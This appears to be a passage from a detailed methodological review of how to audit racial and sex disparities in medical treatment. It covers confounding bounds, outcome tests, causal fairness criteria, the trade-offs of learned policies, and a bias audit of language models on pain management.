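| Asian patients | 1.0% | 15.7% |

Black patients had the highest death rate and were the least likely to get Paxlovid. But deaths were so rare that the bounds without assumptions about unrecorded severity were useless. Clinicians gave the drug to far more people than would have died without it, so the treated patients could have included all of those who needed it or none.

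The researchers therefore added a limit on hidden confounding, γ (gamma). Among patients with the same recorded characteristics x, it restricts how differently clinicians treated those who would have died without the drug and those who would have survived:

> 1/γ ≤ P(treated | would survive untreated, x) / P(treated | would die untreated, x) ≤ γ

If γ is 1, hidden information about risk did not affect treatment. If γ is 1.11, patients in either category could be up to 1.11 times as likely to get the drug as patients in the other. At that value, if deaths are rare and 10% of patients got the drug, between about 9.0% and 11.1% of those who needed it got it.

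The ranges for Black and White patients did not overlap up to a γ of 1.11, and those for Black and Asian patients did not overlap up to 1.21. For comparison, the researchers measured how much a recorded condition, diabetes, changed the predicted probability of treatment. The largest ratio was 1.09. They concluded that the disparities were real unless an unrecorded factor had more influence than diabetes.

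The margin between 1.11 and 1.09 is small, and diabetes is a weak benchmark. It greatly increases the risk of severe COVID-19, but in these data it changed the probability of treatment by at most 9%. The researchers did not report the same comparison for age, which could have a stronger influence. They adjusted for only seven characteristics (age, diabetes, obesity and four heart, lung or circulatory conditions) and did not adjust for vaccination. If vaccination doubled the chance of getting Paxlovid, and 50% of the patients who would survive untreated were vaccinated compared with 30% of those who would die untreated, that alone would produce a γ of 1.15.

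However, the Black-White gap is harder to explain by hidden information than γ = 1.11 alone would imply. The two ranges meet at that value only if hidden information pushed treatment in opposite directions, with clinicians favouring higher-risk patients among Black people and lower-risk patients among White people. If a hidden factor affected only one group, γ would have to be about 1.23. A factor that worked the same way and equally strongly in both groups would leave the ratio between their treatment rates almost unchanged. Vaccination could therefore explain the gap only if it influenced treatment much more among White patients than among Black patients.

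The assumption of stable risk is also questionable, because the Omicron variant was spreading when Paxlovid became available. A uniform fall in the death rate would barely affect the result, but a change in which kinds of patients died would matter. The researchers dropped sites that treated fewer than 10% of patients, in case those sites had under-reported treatment. If Black patients more often went to sites that did prescribe little Paxlovid, the audit would miss that part of the disparity.

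This is reasonable evidence that high-risk Black patients got the drug less often, but it doesn't prove that clinicians were biased, because patients may have differed in how soon they sought care or whether they accepted the drug. The method also suits new treatments better than old ones. Vasopressors, for example, have been used for so long that no recent intensive-care records show how patients fare without them.

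### Comparing benefits instead of treatment rates

Another way economists deal with hidden information is to examine the results of decisions. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) contrasts this *outcome test*, which the economist Gary Becker introduced, with the usual *benchmark test*, which compares decision rates. If a bank's minority borrowers repay their loans more often than its White borrowers, the bank may be approving only exceptionally qualified minority applicants.

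In medicine, the equivalent question is how much a patient must be expected to benefit before clinicians will treat. If clinicians require a larger expected benefit before treating women than before treating men, the women who only just qualify for treatment will gain more from it than the men who only just qualify. The auditor doesn't have to know everything the clinicians saw, because the effect of their judgement should show up in patients' outcomes.

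Records don't show which patients only just qualified for treatment, and the average benefit among everyone treated can be misleading. Suppose benefit is the increase in a patient's chance of survival, in percentage points. Clinicians at hospital A treat anyone who would gain at least 2 points. Clinicians at hospital B treat men who would gain at least 2 points, but women only if they would gain at least 4.

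| Treated patients | Gain of 2 points | Gain of 4 points | Gain of 10 points | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men at either hospital | 100 | 100 | 100 | 5.3 points |
| Women at hospital A | 200 | 75 | 25 | 3.2 points |
| Women at hospital B | 0 | 250 | 50 | 5.0 points |

Hospital A applies the same treatment threshold to everyone, and hospital B holds women to a higher one. At both hospitals, treated women gain less on average than treated men, which could be misread as evidence that women face a lower threshold. The averages mislead because they include patients far above the threshold, and fewer of the women are that far above it. Economists call this the problem of *infra-marginality*.

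Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, found that infra-marginality could also make the outcome test misleading in real data, using 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina. Their alternative, the *threshold test*, estimates each group's distribution of risk together with the decision threshold applied to that group.

### Benefit from heart-attack treatment

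In *Identifying Provider Prejudice in Healthcare*, Chandra and Staiger (2010) adapted the outcome test to medicine. They studied 138,957 older Americans who had heart attacks in 1994 and 1995. The treatment was reperfusion (reopening the blocked artery) within 12 hours. More than 90% of treated patients got clot-dissolving drugs, and the others had a procedure. After adjustment for detailed clinical characteristics, women were still 0.8 percentage points less likely than men to be treated, and Black patients were 4.2 points less likely than White patients.

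In Chandra and Staiger's model, clinicians treat a patient when the expected benefit exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is the same for everyone, treated men and women with the same probability of treatment should benefit equally on average. If women face a higher threshold, treated women should benefit more. The researchers therefore weighted patients so that each comparison covered people with similar probabilities of treatment.

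| | Treated within 12 hours | Gain in 30-day survival from treatment, after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 21% | 2.4 points |
| Women | 16% | 1.4 points |
| White patients | 19% | 1.3 points |
| Black patients | 12% | −0.7 points |

Women and Black patients appeared to benefit less, although neither difference was statistically significant. Without weighting, the difference was 1.4 points instead of 1.0 between men and women, and 2.6 instead of 2.0 between White and Black patients. Infra-marginality therefore accounted for some of the unweighted differences.

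Chandra and Staiger found no evidence of prejudice. They suggested *statistical discrimination* instead, meaning that clinicians used sex and race as signs of how much a patient would benefit. Their definition of prejudice includes clinicians who wrongly believe that Black patients benefit less, because that mistake would also raise the threshold for treating them.

Prejudice against Black patients could be larger than prejudice against women and still fit their figures. At the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, Black patients gain about 0.35 points more than comparable White patients, which is small in absolute terms but about a quarter of the White patients' gain. For women, the equivalent limit is about 0.2 points, or 7% of the men's gain.

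Unrecorded severity can also bias the outcome test. The test needs an accurate estimate of how much treatment helped, though it doesn't need to explain why clinicians treated one patient and not another. If treated patients were sicker in ways the record doesn't show, the estimate will be too low, as it was for ventilation. Heart attacks were a good choice because the estimate could be checked against trials. Chandra and Staiger estimated that reperfusion raised 30-day survival by 1.9 percentage points overall, and nine trials had found a 1.9-point reduction in deaths at 35 days. This agreement supports the average estimate, but it doesn't confirm the separate estimates for women and Black patients.

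The test also assumes that clinicians assess men and women equally carefully. If they spent less time examining women, they would be worse at identifying those who would benefit most. Treated women would then gain less on average, and the test could wrongly suggest prejudice against men. In these data, however, benefit rose with the probability of treatment at least as steeply in women as in men, which suggests that clinicians were not worse at selecting which women to treat.

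The lower benefit may have different causes in women and Black patients. Women had more early deaths after treatment, which is consistent with a higher risk of stroke from the drugs. Black patients often reached hospital later, and reperfusion works less well after a delay. Only 43% arrived within six hours of reported chest pain, compared with 54% of White patients. A clinician who applied the same threshold to everyone could therefore still treat Black patients less often because of delays in reaching hospital. The outcome test cannot establish whether that is fair, because the answer depends on the fairness criterion.

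An auditor also learns little about the overall quality of patients' hospitals by comparing the benefit of treatment. In the late 1990s, Black patients went to hospitals with lower survival rates than the hospitals White patients used, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *How Hospital Choice Contributes to Racial Disparities in Heart Attack Treatment*. By the early 2010s, the difference had narrowed to 0.3 percentage points. In *Hospital Allocation and Racial Disparities in Health Care*, Chandra, Kakani and Sacarny (2024) attribute the narrowing to faster improvement at the hospitals that tended to treat Black patients, not to Black patients moving to better ones. A study of clinicians' thresholds would have missed both the disparity and its decline.

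## Applying fairness criteria to the results

Even when an auditor trusts the estimates, someone must still decide whether the pattern of care is fair, and different definitions of fairness can give opposite answers for the same patients. In a hypothetical hospital, 100 men and 100 women have the same disease, and a drug could save some of them.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would survive only with the drug | 40 | 20 |
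| Would survive either way | 30 | 50 |
| Would die either way | 30 | 30 |

If clinicians could identify exactly which patients the drug would save, they would treat 40% of the men and 20% of the women, and 70 men and 70 women would survive. Survival would be equal despite the different treatment rates, and everyone who needed the drug would get it.

### Choosing the criterion before the analysis

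An auditor who chooses a criterion after seeing these figures can choose one that supports the conclusion they expected. They could report treatment rates if they expected bias against women, or survival if they expected none. Trying several criteria also raises the risk of a false alarm, as testing many groups does.

Before anyone knows which group each criterion would favour, the auditor should write down the fairness formula, the groups to compare, the largest difference to tolerate and the outcome that counts as a benefit. The choice of outcome matters as much as the formula, because a drug that raises blood pressure within an hour may not save lives. Consulting patients and clinicians at this stage also helps. The auditor can report other criteria afterwards, labelled as secondary.

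### Equal treatment rates

The simplest criterion compares the share of each group that clinicians treat:

> P(treated | men) = P(treated | women)

Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*, call this *action fairness*. For a choice among several treatments, Chen, Qian and Chen (2026), in *FairITR*, measure the violation by adding up the differences for each treatment k:

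> ½ × Σ |P(treatment k | men) − P(treatment k | women)|

The result is 0 if both groups get every treatment equally often and 1 if they have no treatment in common. It is 0.2 when clinicians treat exactly the patients the drug would save.

An auditor can check demographic parity, which requires equal treatment rates across groups, without outcome data or a model of severity, so poor measurement of women's illness can't distort the result. The criterion suits treatments that both groups need equally often. Nearly every patient with sepsis needs antibiotics, for example, so a large difference in how often men and women receive them would be hard to justify.

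Requiring equal treatment rates works badly when groups differ in need. To treat 30% of each sex in the invented hospital, clinicians would have to withhold the drug from 10 men whom it would save and give it to 10 women whom it wouldn't. A hospital that chose 30% of each sex by lottery would also meet the requirement, although it would save only about 12 of the 40 men and 6 of the 20 women whom the drug could save.

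Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, give a non-medical example in which sending equal shares of natives and foreigners on a course in the local language would waste the native speakers' time. They consider the criterion most relevant when a treatment helps both groups, even if it helps one more than the other.

### Equal rates among patients in the same state

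The cross-group comparison tests a different criterion, which allows treatment to depend on illness:

> P(treated | s, men) = P(treated | s, women), for every state s

Treating patients in the same state alike is easy to confuse with treating groups equally often. Frauen and colleagues introduce action fairness as the idea that people who differ only in sex or race should get the same decision, but their formal definition also requires the decision to be unrelated to sex or race across the whole population. Suppose a blood test in the invented hospital is positive in exactly the 40 men and 20 women whom the drug would save. Clinicians who treat everyone with a positive test treat patients in the same state alike, but they don't treat men and women equally often.

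Clinicians can follow this criterion at the bedside, and an auditor can check it without knowing how well the treatment works. However, it does not correct for misleading measurements in the recorded state or for any harm from earlier delays in care.

### Equal rates among patients with the same response

*Principal fairness*, which Kosuke Imai and Zhichao Jiang introduced, compares patients for whom the treatment would have the same consequences:

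> P(treated | r, men) = P(treated | r, women), for every response group r

A response group contains patients who have the same two potential outcomes, one if treated and the other if untreated. A yes-or-no outcome gives four groups: the three in the table above and patients whom the treatment would harm.

Clinicians satisfy this criterion if they treat the 40 men and 20 women whom the drug would save and nobody else. Requiring them to treat 30% of each sex violates it, because they would then treat 75% of the men the drug would save but 100% of the women it would save.

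Equal treatment rates and principal fairness are compatible here only if treatment does not depend on need. If clinicians treat a share p of the patients whom the drug would save and a share q of the others, regardless of sex, the overall rates are 0.4p + 0.6q for men and 0.2p + 0.8q for women. These rates are equal only when p equals q.

The main objection is that nobody can observe a patient's response group. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, prove that even unlimited data from a trial would not generally reveal how many patients are in each group. In the invented hospital, a trial would show that 50% of women survive without the drug and 70% with it. Those rates would result if the drug saved 20 women in every 100 and harmed none, but also if it saved 50 and killed 30.

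Researchers therefore need a further assumption. Imai and Jiang assumed that treatment never makes the outcome worse, which is plausible for some decisions but not for most drugs and operations. The treatment rate among patients who need treatment avoids part of the problem because need depends only on what would happen without treatment.

### Coronary bypass surgery

*Causal Fairness Assessment of Treatment Allocation with Electronic Health Records* (Zhang, Richter and colleagues, 2022) applied principal fairness to treatment decisions for patients with narrowed heart arteries. The two treatments were bypass surgery, which routes blood around the narrowing, and percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), which widens the artery from inside. Most studies find that bypass surgery has better long-term results, but it costs more and requires a longer hospital stay.

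The researchers used the records of 21,213 patients at a New York hospital. Of these, 6,077 had bypass surgery and 15,136 had PCI, and none had previously had either procedure. The patients included 7,260 women and 3,304 people recorded as Black or African American. The outcome was a heart attack within a year.

Zhang and colleagues assumed that a patient's two possible outcomes are unrelated once the recorded characteristics are known, instead of assuming that bypass surgery is never worse than PCI. They fitted separate models of heart-attack risk after bypass surgery, heart-attack risk after PCI, and the probability of having bypass surgery.

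Each patient then counts partly in all four response groups. For example, if a patient's risk of a heart attack is 30% after PCI and 10% after bypass surgery, the chance that only bypass surgery would prevent a heart attack is 0.3 × 0.9, or 27%. The patient therefore counts as 0.27 of a person in that group. The researchers used these weights to average the probability of bypass surgery among men and among women.

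| Response group | Men given bypass | Women given bypass | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heart attack after either procedure | 29.6% | 25.2% | −4.4 (−6.7 to −2.1) |
| Heart attack only after PCI | 24.5% | 16.8% | −7.7 (−11.2 to −4.2) |
| Heart attack only after bypass | 26.5% | 28.1% | +1.6 (−1.5 to 4.8) |
| Heart attack after either procedure | 34.0% | 32.7% | −1.3 (−3.7 to 1.2) |

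Women were less likely than men to have bypass surgery in two of the four groups. The difference was largest among patients who would avoid a heart attack only with bypass surgery, where women had the operation 31% less often in relative terms.

In three groups, Black patients had bypass surgery less often than other patients. The difference was 5.4 percentage points among those who would do well after either procedure, 7.2 among those who needed bypass surgery to avoid a heart attack, and 8.7 among those who would have a heart attack after either procedure.

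Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis without two social factors, insurance and neighbourhood deprivation. The results hardly changed. The largest sex difference went from 7.7 to 7.6 points, and the largest racial difference from 8.7 to 8.8. They suggest that the hundreds of diagnoses and drugs in a medical record already carry much of the same information, and they warn against concluding that social factors don't matter.

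These differences are worth investigating, but the response groups are doubtful. In the invented hospital, if the records gave no way to tell the women apart, the researchers' assumption would imply that the drug saves 35 women and kills 15, when it actually saves 20 and kills none. The assumption fails whenever something unrecorded, such as frailty, makes a patient do badly under both treatments. The researchers tested their method in a simulation, but they drew each patient's two outcomes separately, so the test could not expose this problem.

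It also seems odd that the largest group of both men and women was those who would have a heart attack after either procedure. With four groups, the largest must include at least a quarter of patients, far more than one would expect to have a heart attack in the year after these procedures. The records may be counting heart attacks that led to the procedure. Another odd result is that the men who needed bypass surgery to avoid a heart attack had it less often than men in any other group. A hospital can satisfy principal fairness even if it gives a treatment mostly to the wrong patients, as long as it does so equally for men and women.

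Unmeasured differences in illness could also affect the results. The study used diagnoses, medications, age and social factors, but not the number and position of blocked arteries, which weigh heavily in the choice of bypass surgery. If women more often had a single narrowed artery, clinicians would have had a good reason to choose PCI for them. The researchers also had to exclude about half the patients in the hospital's database because their race was not recorded.

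### Treatment by expected benefit

Clinicians can't know who will respond, but they can estimate how much a patient like this one gains on average. For a patient in state s, the expected benefit is:

> Δ(s) = P(survives with treatment | s) − P(survives without treatment | s)

Here the state may include sex. *Benefit fairness*, which Plečko and Bareinboim propose as a minimum requirement, compares patients with the same expected benefit:

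> P(treated | Δ = δ, men) = P(treated | Δ = δ, women), for every level of benefit δ

A simple procedure satisfies this fairness criterion. If there is enough treatment for every patient with a positive expected benefit, they all receive it. If not, the patients with the highest expected benefit receive it first. When the remaining supply can't cover everyone with the same expected benefit, a lottery decides who is treated, with the same chance for men and women. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that no other policy with the same supply achieves a better average outcome, so this kind of fairness doesn't worsen the average outcome if the benefit estimates are right.

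In the invented hospital, perfect estimates select the same 40 men and 20 women as principal fairness. The two criteria give different results when the estimates are imperfect. Suppose the records still identify all 40 men whom the drug would save, but only 10 of the 20 women. The records can't distinguish the other 10 women from 10 whom it wouldn't save, so each of these 20 women has an expected benefit of 50 percentage points.

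Clinicians might require a benefit above 60 points if the drug has serious side effects, but might accept anything above 40 if the side effects are milder.

| | Men, threshold 60 | Women, threshold 60 | Men, threshold 40 | Women, threshold 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 40 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Share treated of those the drug would save | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Share treated of all others | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% |
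| Survivors | 70 | 60 | 70 | 70 |

Both thresholds satisfy benefit fairness, because clinicians apply the same threshold to everybody. Neither satisfies principal fairness. At the higher threshold, 10 women die because the records are less informative about women. At the lower threshold, 10 women and no men risk side effects without benefiting from the treatment.

Equal treatment rates would mean treating 30 women and 30 men. Treating 30 women was wasteful when clinicians knew which 20 would benefit, but now that they don't know, it is the only sure way to save all 20. Treating only 30 men is still a mistake because it leaves 10 to die.

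An auditor who checks only benefit fairness would miss the cause of the women's deaths, so the audit should also report, for each group, how well the estimates separate patients who benefit from those who don't. A better test for women would solve the problem without a separate threshold. The estimates can also be wrong on average. If a model trained mostly on men estimated the benefit for the 20 uncertain women at 30 points instead of 50, even the lower threshold would exclude them, and the policy would still appear to satisfy benefit fairness.

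The two criteria can conflict even when the records are equally good for both sexes. In Plečko and Bareinboim's invented example of cancer surgery, men and women with equally severe disease benefit equally, but men's disease is more severe on average. Surgeons operate on everyone whose disease is above a set severity, regardless of sex, which means 75% of the men and 25% of the women. Among patients whom surgery would save, they operate on 87.5% of the men and 50% of the women, because a larger share of those women fall below the cut-off.

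The surgeons in the example then learn that women's disease is milder because regular screening catches it earlier. Under Plečko and Bareinboim's *causal benefit fairness*, decision-makers can treat a causal path like this as unfair and recalculate each woman's benefit as if her disease were as advanced as a man's. This equalizes surgery rates here, but it is an odd remedy, since more women would have operations because their screening had worked. The method makes more sense when the difference in benefit results from poor care.

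### Who gets a ventilator

Plečko and Bareinboim also applied benefit fairness to real decisions about mechanical ventilation in MIMIC-IV. They excluded patients who went on a ventilator immediately on arrival. Clinicians ventilated 5,404 (10.6%) of the remaining 50,827 patients within 48 hours.

The outcome was blood oxygen saturation over the three hours after ventilation began. Patients at 97% or above scored 0, and those below scored minus the square of the shortfall in percentage points, so 95% scored −4 and 93% scored −16. For patients who were not ventilated, the researchers used the three hours starting 12 hours after admission. They used sex, age, SOFA score, breathing rate and the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood to estimate each patient's benefit from ventilation.

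When the researchers sorted patients into ten groups by expected benefit, women in every group were less likely than men to get a ventilator. The researchers then designed a policy that ventilated the same number of patients. It treated everyone in the top 10% by benefit and a random 60% of the next 1%, with the same chance for each sex. A third policy also removed the direct effect of sex on the estimated benefit.

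| Policy | Men's ventilation rate minus women's | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' decisions | 2.2 points | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Highest expected benefit first | 0.9 points | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The same, without the direct effect of sex on benefit | 0.7 points | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Most of the gap disappeared under the second policy. Much of what remained was there because the men were sicker, which benefit fairness allows.

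The analysis shows how to apply the criterion, but it is not strong evidence that women were undertreated. Oxygen saturation three hours later is a poor substitute for survival, and doctors also use ventilators for other reasons, such as protecting the airway of an unconscious patient. The estimates rely on only three clinical measurements, yet ventilation appeared harmful in other studies, which suggests that records omit much of what doctors respond to. If the estimated benefit is wrong, men and women in the same tenth may not have stood to gain equally.

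### Equal outcomes

*Value fairness* concerns how patients fare, whatever treatment they get. Frauen and colleagues write V for a group's average outcome under a policy and define two versions. *Envy-free fairness* limits the difference between groups to a chosen amount α:

> |V(men) − V(women)| ≤ α

*Max-min fairness* chooses the policy π that does most for whichever group fares worst:

> choose π to maximise the smaller of V(men) and V(women)

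If a policy can use sex and there is enough treatment for everyone, max-min fairness makes no difference, because each group can have its own best policy without taking treatment from the other. It matters when treatment is scarce, as it would be if the invented hospital had only 30 doses and clinicians again knew exactly whom the drug would save.

| Criterion | Men treated | Women treated | Men who survive | Women who survive |
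|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment rates | 15 | 15 | 45 | 65 |
| Equal chances for those with equal benefit | 20 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Equal or best worst-case outcomes | 25 | 5 | 55 | 55 |

All three choices save 30 people, so they can't be ranked by efficiency. A health service that aims to reduce differences in survival may prefer equal outcomes. But a woman whom the drug would save could reasonably object, since her chance of getting it is 25%, compared with 62.5% for a man.

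Equal outcomes can be a misleading test of clinicians' conduct. If clinicians gave the drug to 20 men whom it would save and refused it to every woman, 50 men and 50 women would survive because the women were already healthier. This result would fully satisfy envy-free fairness.

Strict equality can also require *levelling down*, which means making one group worse off without helping the other. If the drug could save 10 of the women who now die either way, the best policy would leave 80 women and 70 men alive. Equalising those numbers would mean letting 10 women die. Max-min fairness permits the best policy, and so does envy-free fairness if α is at least 10 percentage points.

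### Counterfactual fairness

*Counterfactual fairness* asks whether the decision for one patient would have been the same if that patient had belonged to another group. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, write it roughly as follows, for a patient in group z with recorded characteristics x:

> P(A(z′) = a | x, z) = P(A(z) = a | x, z), for every group z′ and action a

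A(z′) is the action the policy would choose if the patient had belonged to group z′. Changing the group changes everything it influences, not only the sex field in the record.

Suppose the drug saves more men in the invented hospital because being male makes the disease more severe. Counterfactual fairness then requires clinicians to treat each woman as they would if she had been a man with correspondingly worse disease. If 40 of the women would qualify on that basis, clinicians must treat all 40, although the drug would save only 20. In simple cases like this one, where sex has no causes in common with the other variables, the criterion implies equal treatment rates.

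This criterion is useful because it can detect bias in the recorded state. Wang and colleagues studied a programme that assigns phone calls to people at risk of opioid misuse, partly based on the pain they report. They cite research suggesting that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions for cultural reasons. A policy that ignored ethnicity could therefore still assign them fewer calls from a live counsellor.

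A drawback of the criterion is that it removes every influence of the group, including that of legitimate physiological differences. It also depends on a causal model that nobody can check for an individual patient.

To build such a policy, the researchers estimate what each patient's measurements would have been in every group. The simplest method assumes that group membership shifts a measurement by a fixed amount. Suppose creatinine averages 0.8 mg/dL in women and 1.0 in men. A woman whose creatinine is 1.3 is 0.5 above the women's average, so her estimated value as a man is 1.5. A man whose creatinine is 1.5 gets the same pair of values, 1.3 as a woman and 1.5 as a man, so a policy whose only input is this pair must treat the two patients the same.

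For repeated decisions, the criterion has to hold at every step, given the patient's whole history h of states, treatments and rewards:

> P(Aₜ(z′) = a | h) = P(Aₜ(z) = a | h), at every time t

The calculation has to start from the first step, because sex may have influenced earlier measurements that affect the current one. With μ as the model's prediction of the next measurement, the estimated value s′ in the other group is:

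> s′ₜ = sₜ − μ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, z) + μ(s′ₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, z′)

Suppose the model predicts that, after the treatment she received, the woman's creatinine will rise from 1.3 to 1.4, and that a man's would rise from 1.5 to 1.7. Her actual value is 1.5, which is 0.1 above the prediction. Adding this 0.1 to the man's predicted 1.7 gives her new value as a man, 1.8.

*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed shift with percentiles. If a woman's measurement is at the 90th percentile for women with her history, her value as a man is the 90th percentile for men with the corresponding history. This lets sex affect high values more than low ones, but it still assumes that the patient would keep the same rank.

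Both methods hold earlier treatments fixed. If clinicians delayed a woman's vasopressor for three hours, the criterion compares her with a man whose treatment was delayed as long. The next decision can therefore meet the criterion even if the delay was unfair, so an auditor of past care has to examine every decision from the start.

### What it costs to enforce a criterion

Some researchers build a criterion into a policy's training and measure how much the average outcome falls. The loss depends heavily on the data.

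In simulated data on 3,000 people, Frauen and colleagues found that requiring equal treatment rates lowered the average outcome from 1.24 to 1.02. Nearly all the loss fell on the group already worse off, whose average dropped from 0.74 to 0.01. Adding max-min fairness raised that group's average to 0.73 but lowered the other group's from 1.45 to 0.73. In real data on free health insurance, requiring equal rates lowered the estimated value by about 5%.

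Bearth and colleagues used simple decision trees to assign 64,262 unemployed people in Switzerland to job programmes. To make the assignments more equal, they replaced each person's age, earnings and education with a rank among people of the same gender and nationality. The association between group and programme fell from 0.27 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Average employment over 31 months stayed at 17.88 months, but sending everyone on a computer course would have achieved 17.87 months, so tailoring the assignments provided little benefit that the ranking could have reduced.

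Ranking men and women separately gives each sex its own treatment cut-off, so a man and a woman with otherwise identical records can get different treatment. That might be sensible for creatinine, because the same level can indicate different kidney function in men and women. It would be harder to defend for blood pressure if the same pressure were equally dangerous in both.

FairITR, a method from Chen and colleagues, trains one neural network to choose treatments and another to predict the patient's group from the first network's internal calculations. The first network is also trained to make that prediction difficult. In a trial of aspirin and heparin with 19,435 stroke patients, the researchers compared patients from richer and poorer countries. FairITR reduced the difference in recommended treatments to 3.7 percentage points, from 6.7 under the best-performing conventional method. The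 estimated share of patients alive and independent after six months was no lower, at 38.4% compared with 37.9%. In data on heart catheters, with groups defined by insurance, the difference in treatment fell from 4.6 to 1.2 points, and the estimated outcome was half a point worse than under the best other method, which was within the margin of error. The researchers did not test groups defined by sex or race.

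Wang and colleagues found that, in simulations of repeated decisions, policies trained for counterfactual fairness earned less reward than a policy that used all the data, because they gave up information about the group. The researchers suggest mixing the two kinds of policy to set the balance between fairness and reward.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues used records of 207 patients from the opioid programme, with one decision a week for 12 weeks. They measured unfairness as the share of decisions that would change if the patient's group changed.

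| Policy | Unfairness by ethnicity | Value | Unfairness by sex | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all the data | 0.46 | 57.26 | 0.66 | 57.49 |
| Leaves out the group | 0.17 | 57.36 | 0.06 | 57.49 |
| Trained for counterfactual fairness | 0.10 | 57.26 | 0.09 | 57.28 |
| Random choice | 0.00 | 56.92 | 0.00 | 57.02 |

For ethnicity, the special training gave the fairest result apart from random choice, with no measurable drawback. For sex, leaving the field out worked slightly better than the special training. The researchers had to estimate unfairness with the same technique they used to train their policy, which may make the policy look fairer than it is.

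The values in the table differ by less than 0.5, while the standard deviation between repeated runs was between 0.5 and 0.8. Choosing calls at random did almost as well as the best policy. Applying fairness criteria seems to worsen results only slightly here, partly because the data contain little evidence that tailoring the calls helped anyone.

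## Checking a learned policy's own recommendations by group

An audit of past care shows how clinicians treated women and men, but a hospital that plans to use a learned policy also needs to know what the policy would recommend. An auditor can change a patient's recorded sex or race and see whether the recommendation changes. The auditor can also estimate how each group would fare if clinicians followed the policy.

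### Changing only the sex or race field

An auditor can run a policy twice on the same patient, which nobody can do with a clinician. The auditor changes the sex entry in each recorded state from female to male, leaves everything else the same, and records how the probability of each treatment changes. If the policy's probability of giving a severely ill woman a vasopressor rises from 0.60 to 0.70, the policy is using the sex field directly. The auditor should report the average signed change at each level of severity and the share of patients whose recommendation changes.

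A policy can be right to change its recommendation when a patient's recorded sex or race is swapped. The same creatinine level, for example, usually means worse kidney function in a woman than in a man, so a good policy might treat them differently. Clinicians have to judge whether physiology justifies the change. The swap can also produce a patient who could not exist, such as a man with pregnancy-related sepsis, for whom the policy's output means little.

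The test misses other variables that carry the same information. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are equally and severely ill, and clinicians gave a vasopressor to 70% of the men and 60% of the women. Of these patients, 80 men and 20 women weigh more than 70 kg. A researcher deletes the sex field and trains an imitation policy using weight alone. The policy learns a treatment rate of 68% for heavier patients and 62% for lighter ones.

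| | Men | Women | Change when the auditor swaps the sex field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy that uses sex | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Policy that uses weight but not sex | 66.8% | 63.2% | none |

The second policy passes the field-swap test perfectly, but it still recommends the drug less often for women. Weight alone is only a rough guide to sex. If the policy also used height, haemoglobin and creatinine, the gap could return to nearly 10 points. Race can also be inferred from records that no longer state it, as Adam and colleagues showed when they predicted it from redacted nursing notes.

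Deleting the field can also do harm, because a policy that can't distinguish women from men may underestimate kidney failure in women.

To find the gap that the swap misses, the auditor has to compare recommendations for real men and women who are equally ill, adjusting only for characteristics that justify different treatment, such as blood pressure and lactate. Adjusting for every input would hide any gap, because a policy without a sex field always gives identical recommendations for identical inputs. In the example, men and women of the same weight get the same recommendation. Counterfactual fairness goes further than the swap by changing everything that sex influences, but it requires a causal model.

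An auditor can also change a clinical measurement. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) proposes altering patients' physiology in controlled steps and checking whether a sepsis policy responds in line with the guidelines. An auditor could run the same test on each group and compare the responses. If lowering blood pressure by 10 mm Hg raises the probability that the policy recommends a vasopressor by 20 percentage points for men but only 10 for women who started at the same pressure, the policy reacts less to the same deterioration in women.

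### A field-swap audit of language models

Language models are easy to test this way because the auditor only has to change a word or a name. Researchers have begun to propose them as treatment policies, for example in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026). Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested whether language models rate pain or offer opioids differently by race and sex. Doctors in the United States have long given minority patients less pain treatment than White patients, and a model could learn that pattern from text.

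The audit covered 17 models in 24 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. Seventeen configurations answered 50 cases from Q-Pain, a set of clinician-written pain cases. The other seven answered only six cases, which the researchers had drafted with a language model's help. Each case came in eight otherwise identical versions, one each for men and women of four races. The text stated the patient's race and sex in one condition and suggested them through a name in the other, although pronouns in the Q-Pain cases still revealed the patient's sex.

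Each configuration answered each version of a Q-Pain case three times under each condition, giving 2,400 answers. The researchers compared every answer with the one for a White man in the same case, using the same random seed where the software allowed it. They averaged the differences within each case before testing them.

None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing across the whole study. On the Q-Pain cases, the largest difference in rated pain was 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the data ruled out differences much above 0.25. The opioid results were less precise and could not exclude differences of up to about 16 percentage points in how often a model offered an opioid or chose the high dose. In a smaller study of four models on the six drafted cases, the limit was about 20 percentage points or more.

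Six differences remained significant after a correction within a single configuration, and all favoured Black patients. Four were slightly higher pain ratings. The other two came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on, which offered opioids about 10 percentage points more often to Black men and Black women than to White men. All six appeared when the text stated the patient's race. Young and Matthews suggest that training may have taught models to respond carefully to an explicit label, but they did not test this.

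Two of the findings show how the test can mislead. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the models repeated it in 61% to 100% of answers. An audit with those cases would have found no bias because the models were copying the rating instead of assessing the pain. In the main study, one model seemed to rate every other group's pain higher than White men's, but the difference came mostly from one of the two White men's names, Greg Baker. If the study had used only that name for White men, the researchers could have mistaken the effect of one name for a racial difference.

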